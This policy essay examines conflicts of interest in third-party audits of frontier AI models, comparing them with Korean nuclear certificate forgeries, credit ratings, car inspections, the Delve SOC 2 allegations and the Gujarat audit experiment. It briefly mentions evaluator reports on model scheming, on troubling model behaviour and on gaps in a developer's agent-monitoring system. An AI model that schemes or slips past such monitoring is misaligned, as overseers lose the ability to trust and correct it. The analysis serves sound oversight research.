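### Why developers want to choose when outsiders test

*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include leading developers, gives developers' reasons for not sending every model to every evaluator. The Forum thinks outside assessment should complement internal testing, not replace it, because internal teams know their own systems best. Few outside organisations can do the job rigorously and securely, and few experts know both AI testing and a field such as biology. A leak could also expose a company's training data or model weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so the Forum wants assessors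 to receive only the information they need.

Repeating a whole set of tests takes time and computing power, and the same model can give different answers on different runs. The Forum suggests concentrating on results that are surprising, critical to safety or close to a danger threshold. For models far below any threshold, a limited check of the developer's own work may be enough.

Third-party assessment covers several kinds of work, according to the Forum. Some outsiders confirm a developer's results by repeating its tests or reviewing its reasoning. Others challenge those results with their own methods. Specialists may also design tests for the developer's internal use, which adds expertise but isn't an independent check. A system card that mentions an outside organisation could mean any of these, so readers need to know which kind of work the organisation did.

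The security argument is the Forum's strongest, since a company can't take back leaked weights. But four competing developers gave METR access to their best internal models and a good deal of confidential information in early 2026, so fairly deep access is possible. The scarcity argument is partly circular, because there will be few qualified assessors as long as developers buy little assessment. The Forum itself says the field can't develop the depth and scale it needs without a clear economic model.

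The developer decides when outside testing is appropriate, which is the larger difficulty. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored OpenAI's framework 25% on third-party replication of its evaluations. Under the version assessed, OpenAI would work with outside evaluators if it judged that a model needed deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, said in Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) that companies wrote their own rules and that nobody forced them to work with outside experts.

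### One reactor operator and a handful of developers

As Korea's only reactor operator, KHNP could have set the terms of testing for every supplier. No AI buyer has that much power, so a handful of developers largely decide whether to allow testing. A Korean certifier that lost one supplier could look for work from another. An evaluator that loses access to OpenAI's unreleased models can also seek work from Anthropic, but it still cannot test those OpenAI models.

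Unlike JS Cable, AI developers have usually been able to do without an outside report, so dropping an unwelcome evaluator has been easier than corrupting one. This is beginning to change with Illinois' SB 315, a 2026 state law that requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with its rules. Like JS Cable, these developers will then need a report from an auditor they have hired themselves.

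## Does having few auditors make audits worse?

Developers who need an auditor under the Illinois law will have few to choose from, and the Korean cable case makes that look dangerous. The argument is roughly that when only a few organisations can do audits, the same people keep dealing with one another and grow close. Outsiders have few other audits to compare with a doubtful one. A regulator that catches an auditor lying hesitates to shut it down, because nobody else could do its work. With friendly clients and little to fear, auditors have less reason to be truthful, so audits get worse.

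All of this is plausible, but having more auditors wouldn't necessarily make audits better. Korea's record is ambiguous, since forgeries turned up both where there were few testers and where there were many. Credit rating and car inspection offer better evidence, because researchers could compare places with more and less competition.

### Closeness and comparison

A small technical field makes close ties more likely. An engineer who understands steam tests has only a few possible employers, and Saehan TEP's investors included relatives of the people who reviewed its work. But being close to a client is different from depending on it. In a crowded market, a client can threaten to leave even an auditor it barely knows. If the client has no other auditor to hire, its auditor may be safe from pressure even after knowing its staff for twenty years.

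Having more auditors also doesn't let anyone compare their findings unless someone pays two of them to examine the same thing. A second steam laboratory in Korea would have exposed the false cable report only if someone had sent it the same cable. AI evaluators mostly specialise in different risks, so a SecureBio report on biology can't be used to check an Apollo Research report on scheming.

### After Arthur Andersen

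A famous example of the claim about punishment is Arthur Andersen, one of the five accounting firms that audited nearly all large American companies. Its client Enron, an energy company, paid it about $52 million in 2000, a little over half of that for work other than auditing. After Enron collapsed, prosecutors charged Andersen with obstructing justice by destroying documents. A jury convicted the firm in June 2002, and it stopped auditing public companies that August. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the judge had instructed the jury wrongly, but by then little of the firm remained.

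That left four large firms. In 2005 one of them, KPMG, admitted helping wealthy clients evade tax through fraudulent shelters. It agreed to pay $456 million, and prosecutors agreed to drop the criminal charge if it kept to the terms. The attorney general, Alberto Gonzales, explained that convicting an organisation can hurt innocent workers and even the national economy. Many observers concluded that the government, having already destroyed one large firm, did not dare reduce the remaining four to three. The case is imperfect evidence, since KPMG's offence was selling tax shelters rather than signing false audits, and $456 million is a real punishment.

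In 2003, the US Government Accountability Office could not clearly link mergers among audit firms to the price or quality of audits. When it studied the market again in 2008, 82% of the large companies it surveyed said they had three or fewer firms to choose from, partly because a firm that sells a company consulting often can't also audit it. About 60% thought there was too little competition, but the office saw no need for immediate action.

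Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was more worried in 2019, when the same four firms audited 97% of the country's 350 largest listed companies. It proposed giving smaller firms a share of those audits. But it also complained that companies chose auditors they got on with over auditors who would examine them rigorously. Adding firms would not fix that, and might make it easier for companies to find an auditor they get on with.

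So the premise about punishment mostly holds, including for Korea. Only two organisations were accredited for the steam test in 2020, so suspending one would have left the country relying entirely on the other. A government that relied on one of the few evaluators with access to unreleased AI models would be in a similar position if that evaluator published something false.

### Credit ratings and car inspections

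Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) long dominated credit ratings, which tell investors how likely a borrower is to default. The company that issues a bond pays for the rating, and investors read it for free. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used the rise of a third agency, Fitch, to test many policymakers' expectation that more competition would make ratings better.

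In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. In real estate, its average share rose from 17% in 1995–2000 to 42% in 2001–2006, but in the part of the transport industry that includes airlines and trucking, it rose only from 12% to 15%. If competition improves ratings, S&P's and Moody's ratings should have improved most in the industries where Fitch grew most.

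They got worse there. Their ratings rose towards AAA, the top grade, and became a poorer guide to bond yields. S&P's ratings also became worse at predicting default. In one version of the analysis, companies with a speculative rating were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as companies with an investment-grade rating when Fitch's share was low (at the 25th percentile), but only 2.2 times as likely when it was high (at the 75th percentile). If ratings carried no information, the ratio would be 1.

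Becker and Milbourn checked whether Fitch had simply grown in industries where default was hard to predict, and found that accounting ratios predicted default no worse in those industries. Fitch's share also did not follow borrowing or profits, so the agency doesn't seem to have expanded wherever industries were doing well. But the study was not an experiment, and it covered only three agencies, so it can't show what effect thirty would have.

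Investors could easily compare ratings, because S&P and Moody's also rated more than 99.95% of the corporate bonds that Fitch rated. Having several ratings for the same bond did not stop the decline, and it may even have given companies a reason to buy another. From July 2005, a leading bond index classified each bond by the middle of its three ratings instead of the lower of two, so a favorable rating from Fitch could lift a bond out of the junk category.

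One explanation that Becker and Milbourn offer is reputation. A rater that annoys a paying client with a low rating gives up income now to protect its later business. If a rival will take part of that business anyway, the sacrifice is worth less. On this account, concentration makes the regulator more reluctant to close an auditor, but it also gives the auditor more to lose from a scandal. Andersen had a great deal to lose and Enron still ruined it, possibly because the partners who handled Enron cared more about that client than was good for the firm.

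Investors may not demand accurate ratings either. Competition Policy International's *Looking at Credit Rating Agencies Through a Leegin Lens* quotes a complaint that ratings quality "has surprisingly few friends", since issuers want high ratings and investors who already own a bond don't want it downgraded.

Thousands of private facilities inspect cars in New York State. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28,001,355 emissions tests from 11,423 licensed facilities, most of them repair shops. The state sets the rules, and drivers choose which garage tests their car. Garages may not sell passes, but a driver whose car passes is likely to come back, and the garage can earn far more from servicing and repairs than from the test.

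Garages with more competitors nearby passed more cars. Each extra rival, up to about the sixth, added to the effect by a smaller amount. Garages with many rivals were also more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed. New garages were the most lenient when they faced competition, while garages whose customers rarely switched were less likely to be lenient. That last result supports the distinction between closeness and dependence, because loyal customers seem to have made it easier for a garage to be strict.

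Pass rates might be higher in places with many garages because the cars there are cleaner, so Bennett and colleagues used a change in the test to look for cheating. Inspectors measured older cars at the tailpipe, and a mechanic could fake this by running a cleaner car in place of the customer's. From 2004, inspectors checked cars built in 1996 or later by reading faults from the onboard computer, which was harder to fake. Competition made garages significantly more lenient with the cars whose results were easiest to manipulate, which cleaner cars in some neighbourhoods would not explain.

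AI evaluation is probably more like the tailpipe test than the onboard computer, because the evaluator decides which prompts to use, which tools to give the model and how long to keep trying. Slightly lazy choices at each step can make a model look safer without anyone recording a false number.

Competition may do less harm in AI auditing. Bennett and colleagues think competition corrupts most where sellers can't compete on price, and the price of an AI evaluation isn't fixed. In *Competition and Misconduct*, Thanassoulis (2023) uses an economic model to show that markets of many small firms can resist misconduct if firms respond to a new rival by finding a niche, or if the wrongdoing provokes an emotional reaction. AI evaluators have found niches so far, and many of their staff presumably went into the work because the risks frighten them. It is much less clear that these protections would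 last if twenty commercial firms were all selling the same compulsory audit.

### Delve and its two audit firms

Security auditing for software companies already looks like that. To win large customers, a software company usually needs a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant examines how the company protects customers' data. The company chooses and pays the accountant. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* (2026) described a market in which dozens of software vendors promised results in weeks or even hours and sent clients to networks of often small accounting firms. Terry O'Brien, a director at the audit firm Schellman, said any five reports from some high-volume firms were "exactly the same, with a different client logo".

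In March 2026, the month after the article came out, a former client of one vendor, Delve, alleged that the company wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that willing audit firms signed them (DeepDelver 2026, *Delve*). This accusation, made under a pseudonym, was much more serious than one of haste. Delve was a prominent start-up valued at $300 million and had, by its own count, more than 1,700 customers.

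The evidence came from a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of draft reports. DeepDelver counted 494 SOC 2 reports among them and found the same clumsy sentence about security software in 493. Corporate Compliance Insights relayed this as an allegation that 493 of 494 reports were "nearly identical". The count shows only that the reports shared a template, which many honest firms use. It doesn't measure how much the rest of the text differed.

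Of the leaked reports, 259 covered a period of time, typically three months. According to DeepDelver, every one stated that the client had had no security incident, made no significant change of staff and lost no customer during that period. Standard wording can explain identical descriptions of a test, but it is harder to find an innocent explanation for 259 growing companies all keeping their important staff and every customer. Some drafts also contained the auditor's verdict before the client had described its systems.

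Delve denied faking anything. In its *Response to Misleading Claims*, the company said that it gives clients a draft based on templates from the auditors, and that licensed auditors then test the controls independently and issue the final report. It argued that overlapping language is normal because clients adopt the same standard controls. It also said that any client may bring its own auditor.

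Delve's chief executive, Kaushik, soon conceded a little more in *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. He apologised to customers for the inconvenience and wrote that Delve had grown quickly and fallen short of its own standard. The company offered free re-audits, dropped some audit firms from its network and halted all automation involved in audits. Kaushik also called the posts a smear campaign that relied on fabricated claims and data stolen in a cyberattack.

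The two sides therefore agree that the spreadsheet was real and that Delve produced drafts from templates. They disagree about whether an auditor then tested anything. DeepDelver, an anonymous accuser, compared some drafts with the final reports and found nothing new except a digital signature. That would be damning if it were true of most clients, but DeepDelver chose which drafts to compare.

Outside reactions don't settle whether the fraud accusation against Delve is true. The start-up accelerator Y Combinator removed Delve from its directory, according to The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026), and Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal* named several clients that were moving to competitors. The Tech's article, published three weeks after the accusation, mentioned no criminal charge or finding by a regulator.

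The nearest thing to official action came from the AICPA, the American accountants' professional body, and it did not name Delve. Journal of Accountancy's *AICPA guides peer reviewers to address SOC 2 risks* (2026) describes new advice for peer reviewers, the accountants who check other firms' work. The AICPA told them that looking at one SOC 2 file is often not enough. A copied report can look sound until it is compared with others, so if a firm seems to work implausibly fast, the reviewer should take several files, often about five, and look for identical risk assessments, sample sizes and tests. Having many auditors in the market had not led to this comparison, because SOC 2 reports go only to a restricted set of readers and each customer normally sees only its own supplier's.

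SOC 2 clients had many accountants to choose from, but Delve is not a simple counterexample to the argument from concentration, because competition pushed down the price. DeepDelver's employer got Delve to lower its offer from $15,000 to $6,000 by threatening to go to a competitor, and Delve added a second certification and a security test. A director of one audit firm later quoted DeepDelver less than $2,000 for two audits together, which doesn't pay for much examination.

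But DeepDelver also claims that two linked firms, Accorp and Gradient, handled more than 99% of Delve's clients over six months. If so, most clients never used their freedom to choose an auditor. They bought a package from Delve, which supplied one. Losing Delve would have meant losing hundreds of clients at once, so the two firms would have depended on it more than they could have on any single client. Counting the accounting firms in the market would not have revealed this dependence. Journal of Accountancy's *SOC Engagements* (2026) warns accountants about this sort of arrangement, in which control, judgement or financial dependence shifts towards the tool vendor.

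Not all clients want leniency. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that if the certificates were flawed, legal liability might fall on the companies that relied on them. A company that understood this would pay for a real examination. But many seem to have wanted only the document their customers had asked for.

### One assigned auditor or ten chosen ones

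The number of auditors and the client's freedom to choose among them usually change together, but an invented case can separate them. Suppose the law requires an AI developer to have a model audited, the model has a serious flaw, and any given auditor has a one-in-ten chance of being willing to leave the flaw out of its report.

If each auditor independently has a 10% chance of being willing to write a soft report, a developer has a 10% chance of getting one when a public body assigns the only auditor and pays it from a common pool. If the developer instead chooses and pays one of ten auditors, and can find out which are willing, the chance rises to 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, because it needs only one willing auditor. With twenty auditors it would be about 88%, even though the average auditor is as honest as before.

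| Chance of a soft report | One auditor | Ten auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Public body assigns and pays | 10% | 10% |
| Developer chooses and pays | 10% | 65% |

Audits get worse when there are several auditors and the developer chooses among them. Having several does no harm in the top row, where the developer doesn't choose, and letting the developer choose does no harm in the left column, where it has no other auditor to turn to.

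The two figures in the top row don't show an important difference between having one auditor and having ten. If the sole auditor is dishonest, every developer gets a soft report every year, and the regulator has nobody to replace it with. If ten auditors take turns, roughly one report in ten is soft, and there is a 90% chance that the next auditor will report what the last one left out. This part of the argument against concentration still holds, and it is a good reason to want several auditors once somebody other than the client assigns them.

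Real auditors' honesty can change. The New York garages suggest that competition makes assessors more willing to bend the rules. If so, 65% is too low. On the other hand, a developer may not know which auditors would do this, and asking is risky. A common pool, like the fund that Koivula and Tlaie propose, can also fail if its managers want to avoid conflict or come from the industry. An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat provides some evidence that the idea works. It assigned pollution auditors at random and paid them centrally, and their reports became more truthful, but the experiment also changed other things.

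There are also few frontier AI developers to audit. If ten firms competed to audit half a dozen developers, they would have less than one client each on average, and a firm whose only client is OpenAI has a strong reason not to upset it.

Adding evaluators while developers can choose among them would therefore probably make reports less reliable. It would be better to remove that choice first, then pay for at least two or three organisations capable of each important kind of test, so that a regulator could suspend one. The 2026 US bills that would license competing private auditors could help with the second step, but they would not accomplish the first if developers could still choose among the licence holders.

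## Why an assessor would falsify or soften a result

An auditor that can lose its client has a reason to please that client. Whether it goes as far as lying also depends on what it expects to lose. In the simplest version of the choice, falsifying a result pays if

gain > chance of detection × loss if detected

A tester might earn 10 million won from a false report and lose 50 million if it is discovered. Falsifying the report is then profitable on average as long as the chance of discovery is below one in five. The same calculation applies to a supplier who forges a certificate or an engineer who takes a bribe to accept one. Few people weigh the odds this deliberately, but the calculation helps in judging whether a penalty is large enough to deter them.

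### Korea's surcharge for forgers

In December 2014, Korea passed the *Act on the Control and Supervision on Nuclear Power Suppliers, Etc*, which introduced new penalties. If a supplier forges or alters a document about how a nuclear part performs, the energy minister may impose a surcharge of up to 500 million won (roughly $460,000) or three times the profit from the offence, whichever is greater.

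Suppose a supplier makes 1 billion won from parts with a forged certificate. It keeps this profit even if somebody discovers the forgery, and loses nothing except the maximum surcharge of 3 billion won. The break-even point is

1 billion = p × 3 billion, so p = 1/3

where p is the chance of detection. The surcharge therefore deters this supplier only if detection is likelier than one in three. The size of the profit cancels out, so the threshold is the same for any profit above about 167 million won. Below that, the flat limit of 500 million is the larger one and the threshold falls. With a profit of 50 million won, a one-in-ten chance of detection is enough.

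The eight suppliers in the 2012 certificate case delivered parts worth about 820 million won, or roughly 100 million per supplier. Even if the whole price had been profit, the surcharge under the later law would have deterred them if the chance of being caught was about one in five. The surcharge is larger relative to the forger's gain for a supplier of cheap fuses than for a supplier of kilometres of cable.

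These figures assume the maximum penalty, but the minister may impose less. At half the maximum, the supplier with a billion won of profit would be deterred only if the chance of detection were above two in three.

Before 2012, a Korean supplier could reasonably have put the chance of being caught far below one in three. According to WISE, the 62 false equipment qualification reports dated from 1996 to 2012, so some may have gone unnoticed for up to 16 years. Nobody can calculate the true detection rate, because undetected forgeries aren't in the count. A penalty that might come 16 years later is also easy to ignore, since the person who signed the report may have retired by then.

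Most of what investigators knew in 2012 and 2013 began with tips, and people can suffer for giving them. Kim Min-kyu, a sales manager at the parts maker Hyosung, used the company's internal whistleblowing system in 2015 to report corruption in its sales to KHNP. The company fired him, according to an MIT Technology Review article that Green quotes. Prosecutors later charged six people based on his information, but a colleague deciding whether to speak up would probably have paid more attention to the firing.

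Under the 2014 act, forgers also face up to ten years in prison or a fine of up to 100 million won. The threat of prison changes the incentive to forge because an individual serves the sentence, while most of the profit usually goes to a company. An employee who alters a graph may gain only a manager's goodwill, so even a 5% chance of several years in prison should be enough to deter them.

The *Act on the Control and Supervision on Nuclear Power Suppliers, Etc* allows an additional fine of five to ten times any bribe taken by executives and employees of the state nuclear companies. If they keep the bribe and lose nothing else, a fine of five times the bribe deters them when the chance of detection is above one in five, and a fine of ten times deters them when it is above one in ten.

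However, the surcharge applies to companies that supply the state nuclear companies, and the act does not name testing laboratories. A laboratory working for a supplier, as Saehan TEP did, may therefore escape the one penalty that grows with the profit. Prosecutors could still charge its staff, as they did in 2013, before the act existed.

### What the forgers lost

Courts punished individuals in the cable case heavily. The JS Cable adviser, whom Baek identifies only as Eom, received a ten-year sentence. According to the MIT Technology Review count in Green, courts in the wider investigation sentenced 68 people to a total of 253 years, an average of just under four years each. That total covers bribery and collusion as well as forged documents.

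Courts were more lenient in the earlier case, which concerned mostly ordinary parts. Four suppliers went to prison for eight to 14 months, and two KHNP engineers who took bribes from them got 14 months to two years, according to AFP's *S Korea jails nuclear workers over bribe scandal*. Another engineer and two more suppliers received suspended sentences.

The companies had to pay KHNP much less than it sought. KHNP sued JS Cable and others for about 400 billion won over the cable at Shin Kori 3 and 4. Roughly 320 billion of that was for construction delays, which the courts refused to attribute to the cable. The courts recognised about 100 billion won of damage, including the cost of retesting the cable and buying and installing a substitute, but awarded only 13.5 billion because the supply contract limited liability to the total contract amount. Baek reports that the appeal court rejected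 KHNP's argument that the limit should not protect a supplier who had deliberately broken the law.

KHNP therefore had to bear more than 86 billion won of damage that the courts had accepted as real. That seems unfair, but the award could still have been large enough to deter forgery, because deterrence depends on how the forger's loss compares with its profit, regardless of the victim's loss. If a supplier with a 10% profit margin must pay damages equal to the whole contract price, it loses ten times its profit, which is more than it would lose to the surcharge.

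The contract limit ignores how dangerous the product is. Suppliers of safety cable and office furniture would face the same maximum if their contracts were worth the same amount, even though faulty cable could disable a reactor's cooling signals.

A company also can't lose more than it has. By early 2014 JS Cable was in liquidation, according to a summary by Davis that Green quotes. A supplier that expects to go bankrupt if caught is no more deterred by a judgment of 100 billion won than by one of 13.5 billion.

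Bans on bidding should matter more to a healthy company, since a specialised supplier may have nowhere else to sell. After the 2012 certificate forgeries, the government promised to exclude the responsible suppliers for ten years. But in February 2013 KHNP imposed a penalty of only six months, according to the New York Times article that The Himalayan Voice reprinted. KHNP had a reason to be lenient, since it still needed parts and a long ban would have left it with fewer sellers. The 2014 act didn't remove this problem, because under it the state nuclear companies "may" bar a supplier but don't have to.

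Complaints about short bans continued. In Asia Economy's *Half of KEPCO Suppliers' Illegal Acts Involve Corruption and Misconduct* (2020), a lawmaker named Choi partly blamed lenient penalties for repeated bribery among KEPCO's suppliers, not only the nuclear ones. Under the rules Choi described, a supplier that had paid 200 million won or more in bribes could return after a ban as short as three months. The article also counts 59 cases of suppliers submitting false documents.

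### Delay and the regulator's budget

People who did not forge anything can still gain from a forgery. In a claim that failed, KHNP valued the delay to two reactors at about 320 billion won, more than twenty times what the court awarded for the cable. Although the figure is KHNP's own, it suggests how much its managers had at stake. A manager who questioned the cable report before installation would have risked a large, immediate cost. An accident in which the cable mattered would probably never happen, and if it did, someone else might be in charge by then.

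Critics quoted in the New York Times traced this pressure to the demand for cheap electricity, which had led KEPCO to build its plants quickly. KHNP officials could therefore have had a motive to order KEPCO E&C to ignore the false certificates even if nobody bribed them, though this doesn't prove that they gave such an order.

The regulator's experts had no reactor to finish, but opponents of nuclear power said that 60% of KINS's budget came from KHNP, and they saw this as another reason for leniency. That share is not unusual internationally. Min, Kim and Kim (2018), in *An Approach of Financial Stability for Enhancement of Regulatory Independence*, report that the nuclear industry covers about 90% of the American regulator's budget, 94% of the British one's and 72% of the Canadian one's. If the share alone determined how strict a regulator was, the British regulator would be much more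 lenient than the Korean one.

It matters more whether the company that pays can cut the payment after a decision it dislikes. In the United States, Congress approves the nuclear regulator's budget, and the regulator recovers most of the money through fees set out in federal rules. A reactor operator can't withhold its fee because an inspector was strict. An AI developer can usually decline to rehire an evaluator.

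Min and colleagues were worried about a different link in Korea, where some of the money for nuclear regulation came through a fund that also paid for nuclear research and development. They wanted to fund the two separately so that the ministries promoting nuclear power would have less influence. One of the three worked at KINS, which would presumably have benefited from a more independent budget. Their paper doesn't give KINS's own share, so the 60% figure still rests on the opponents' claim.

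### Paying auditors differently in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when an auditor's incentives change comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and published the results in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, factories there with a high potential to pollute had needed a yearly audit. An auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the air and waste water, and sent the report to the factory and the regulator. The factory chose and paid the auditor. The rules had some sensible protections. An auditor could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, needed a new certificate every two years, and could lose it for filing a false report.

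Hardly anyone trusted the system. A proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant in the study, cost around 40,000 rupees, but factories that reported a payment had paid about 24,000 (roughly $480) on average. Some auditors and factories said a report could be bought for as little as 10,000. At these prices, many auditors can't have been taking all the measurements they reported.

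The study covered 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half, chosen at random, stayed under the old system. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each factory an auditor at random, and the factory had to accept it.
- They paid auditors from a central pool, at a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year, which was enough to cover the work and leave a small profit.
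- They had engineering colleges back-check a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning the factory.
- In the second year they tied pay to accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the back-checks got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter got 40,000 and the least accurate quarter got 35,000.

Near the end of the second year, the colleges also took back-check readings at factories under the old system. Auditors there had reported that 93% of factories met the legal limit for particulates, a form of air pollution, but the back-checks found that 59% exceeded it. The auditors had reported 73% of readings as just below the limit, between 75% and 100% of it, compared with 19% of readings in the back-checks. Auditors who invented readings presumably chose numbers that would pass without looking too good.

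Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported about 29% of readings as within the limit. Under the new system, that share fell by 23 percentage points, or about 80%, but auditors still reported suspiciously many particulate readings just under the limit.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they too reported more violations at the factories under the new rules. So the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones, and a reader may learn less from a firm's good reputation than from the terms on which it worked.

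About six months after the last audits, factories under the new system polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 if extreme readings count for less, because a few very dirty factories under the old system account for part of the difference. Nearly all of the reduction came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed.

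The way the regulator penalized violations probably explains this pattern. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where it found pollution above ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was below 1.5 times the limit. Factories slightly over the limit therefore had little to fear from an honest report, but the dirtiest ones risked being shut down. Making audits more truthful would have achieved much less if nobody had acted on them.

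The four changes were introduced together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. Duflo and colleagues think each depended on the others. An auditor with higher pay and no back-checks could keep the extra money or share it with the factory. With back-checks but no assignment, a reputation for leniency would still attract clients. Assignment alone would fail if the fee didn't cover the cost of measuring anything.

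There is weaker evidence that accuracy pay by itself raised reported pollution. Reported pollution jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy pay began, and factories under the old system showed no such jump. But the researchers didn't assign accuracy pay at random, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the jump.

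The experiment also can't show whether auditors skew results deliberately. Duflo and colleagues cite earlier work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved with a client find it psychologically impossible to be impartial. Random assignment both removed the reward for leniency and broke up old relationships, so the results fit either explanation.

The researchers tentatively estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per factory and produced benefits of about $7,300. The reform lasted only two years, and they warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors too.

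AI audits could adopt central payment fairly easily, and Koivula and Tlaie propose something close to it. The other measures are harder to transfer. Gujarat had 42 audit firms working in the first year of the study, enough to assign them at random, but only a few organisations can test a frontier model for any particular danger. Paying auditors for accuracy also requires a reliable second measurement to check against. Two samples taken from the same waste pipe a few days apart should roughly agree, but two competent teams can get very different results from one AI model because they used different prompts or tools. If an evaluator's pay depended on agreeing with a second team, both might settle on the same conventional methods and miss the same things.

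### From forgery to a soft result

An AI evaluator that invented a result to make a dangerous model look safe might gain a repeat contract or continued access to the developer's unreleased models. But it would risk its reputation, and without that nobody would have much reason to read its reports. It could well be caught, because several employees usually see the test records, the developer has its own results, and other people can test the model after release.

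A less thorough evaluation could please the developer nearly as much as a forged one, at a much lower risk. Every sentence in the report would be true, and if the danger came to light later, the evaluator could say that it had worked with the time and access it had. Nobody could easily prove otherwise. By the same calculation that applies to Korean suppliers, soft results should be much more common than forged ones. Koivula and Tlaie similarly write that financial ties can "erode critical scrutiny even when outright fraud never materializes".

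An assessor can soften a result by narrowing the test. An evaluator might ask a model hundreds of questions about dangerous viruses but never give it the software a scientist would use to design one. The report could correctly describe the answers as harmless, and a hurried reader might conclude that the model was harmless too. Cable testing has the same problem, because a laboratory that exposed a cable to steam but skipped the water test could truthfully report a pass.

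Evaluators can also run out of time, or stop testing to meet a developer's release date. A cable laboratory under similar pressure could choose a high activation energy, which shortens the time the cable spends in the oven. That value might be right, so an outsider would find it hard to tell a reasonable judgement from a favour to the client.

With AI there is another difficulty, which is that a model may have an ability that it shows only if somebody works to bring it out. Evaluators call this work elicitation, and part of it is letting the model try repeatedly. Suppose a model can break into a certain computer system on 5% of its attempts, and each attempt is independent:

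| Attempts | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 40% |
| 50 | 92% |

An evaluator who stops after ten attempts has a 60% chance of truthfully reporting that the model never succeeded. An attacker who keeps trying would probably succeed. Better prompts or tools could also raise the 5% success rate per attempt, so weak elicitation can hide more than the table suggests.

Leniency toward a developer can mean a higher or lower score, depending on the test. OpenAI wanted a high result on FrontierMath, but developers usually want a low result on tests for dangerous abilities. An evaluator would help the developer by allowing many attempts on the first kind of test and few on the second.

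Finally, a developer that has to approve a report, as some once did with METR's, may influence the wording without changing any numbers. It could ask the evaluator to move an awkward finding to an appendix, or to write that it "found no evidence" of a danger it did not have time to look for. The evaluator may agree because the change seems small and it wants to evaluate the developer's next model. After several such changes, the report might reassure readers far more than the evaluator's own staff would.

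Nobody has publicly documented a case of an outside evaluator forging a result for a frontier model. This is only mildly reassuring, because the Korean nuclear industry could have made the same claim in 2011, when some of its false reports were already fifteen years old. Outside testing of frontier AI has existed for only a few years, and hardly anyone repeats the evaluators' work on unreleased models. The calculation above is a better reason to think forgery is rare, at least while evaluators depend heavily on their reputations and have softer methods available.

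### Evaluators that publish bad news

Evaluators sometimes publish findings that are unwelcome to developers. METR's October 2026 report described gaps in the system OpenAI used to monitor its own AI agents, and the UK AI Security Institute has reported troubling behaviour in models from leading developers. Both evaluators depend on those companies for access, so this dependence doesn't always soften their reports.

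Published critical evaluations are evidence against the most cynical view of AI evaluation, but they don't show how often evaluators hold back, because readers can't see the criticism that went unpublished. Published criticism may also do a developer little harm. If a company can say that it invited outside evaluators and fixed the problems they found, an unfavourable report might even improve its reputation. A finding that forced the company to cancel a profitable model would be a harder test of both the evaluator and the developer.

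Unlike Saehan TEP, METR and the UK institute also don't depend on fees from the companies they examine. Their conduct is therefore weak evidence of how a commercial firm will behave when a developer has to buy an audit and can choose the auditor. In Gujarat, the same audit firms reported more honestly under one set of terms than under the other.

Payment doesn't always corrupt an assessor, however. Saehan TEP paid the Canadian laboratory, which still reported that the cable had failed. Perhaps one Korean customer was too small a part of the laboratory's business to be worth lying for. But only that customer received the result, whereas METR and the UK institute can publish theirs, which would make it much harder for a developer to alter them unnoticed.

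## How to check that an attestation is true

While KHNP relied on a false account of the steam test, the correct one was in a laboratory's files in Canada. Anyone who asked the laboratory for its report would have discovered the forgery. Asking Saehan TEP whether its own report was genuine would have achieved nothing, because Saehan TEP really had issued it. A checker therefore needs to know which of four things is in doubt:

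- Did the named assessor issue this document?
- Does it report the result that the assessor obtained?
- Is the thing the assessor tested the thing now in use?
- Was the test adequate for the conclusion?

### What was false in each Korean case

| Case | Named assessor issued it? | Reports the result obtained? | Tested item is the one in use? | Test adequate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certificates that suppliers forged, 2003–2012 | No | Probably no test behind it | Unknown | Unknown |
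| Control cable | Yes, Saehan TEP did | No | Probably | Yes, since the cable failed it |
| Certifiers that skipped tests, 2014 | Yes | No, where they invented results | Unknown | No, a required repeat was missing |
| Old test reports used again | Often, but for another item | Probably | Probably not | Unknown |
| Counterfeit bearings, 2025 | Unknown | Unknown | No | Unknown |

The forged certificates were the easiest to catch. Every certificate had to come from one of the 12 bodies that Power Magazine mentions, so KHNP could have sent each body a list of certificate numbers once a year and asked which ones it didn't recognise.

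That would not have helped with the bearings, because even a genuine certificate would have described a different bearing. Asia Economy reports that 718 counterfeit bearings reached four nuclear plants, Hanul, Hanbit, Saeul and Kori, according to data that KHNP gave a lawmaker.

None of the Korean scandals was mainly about a poor test, though the skipped repeat tests come closest. A clearer example of a poor test would be a laboratory leaving out the water test that follows the steam.

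### How Korean investigators authenticated documents

Investigators checked documents from Korean testers by visiting each tester and comparing KHNP's copy with the original. This works well against suppliers, who can alter their own copy but not the one in the tester's files. If a supplier invented the whole certificate, the tester will have no original on file.

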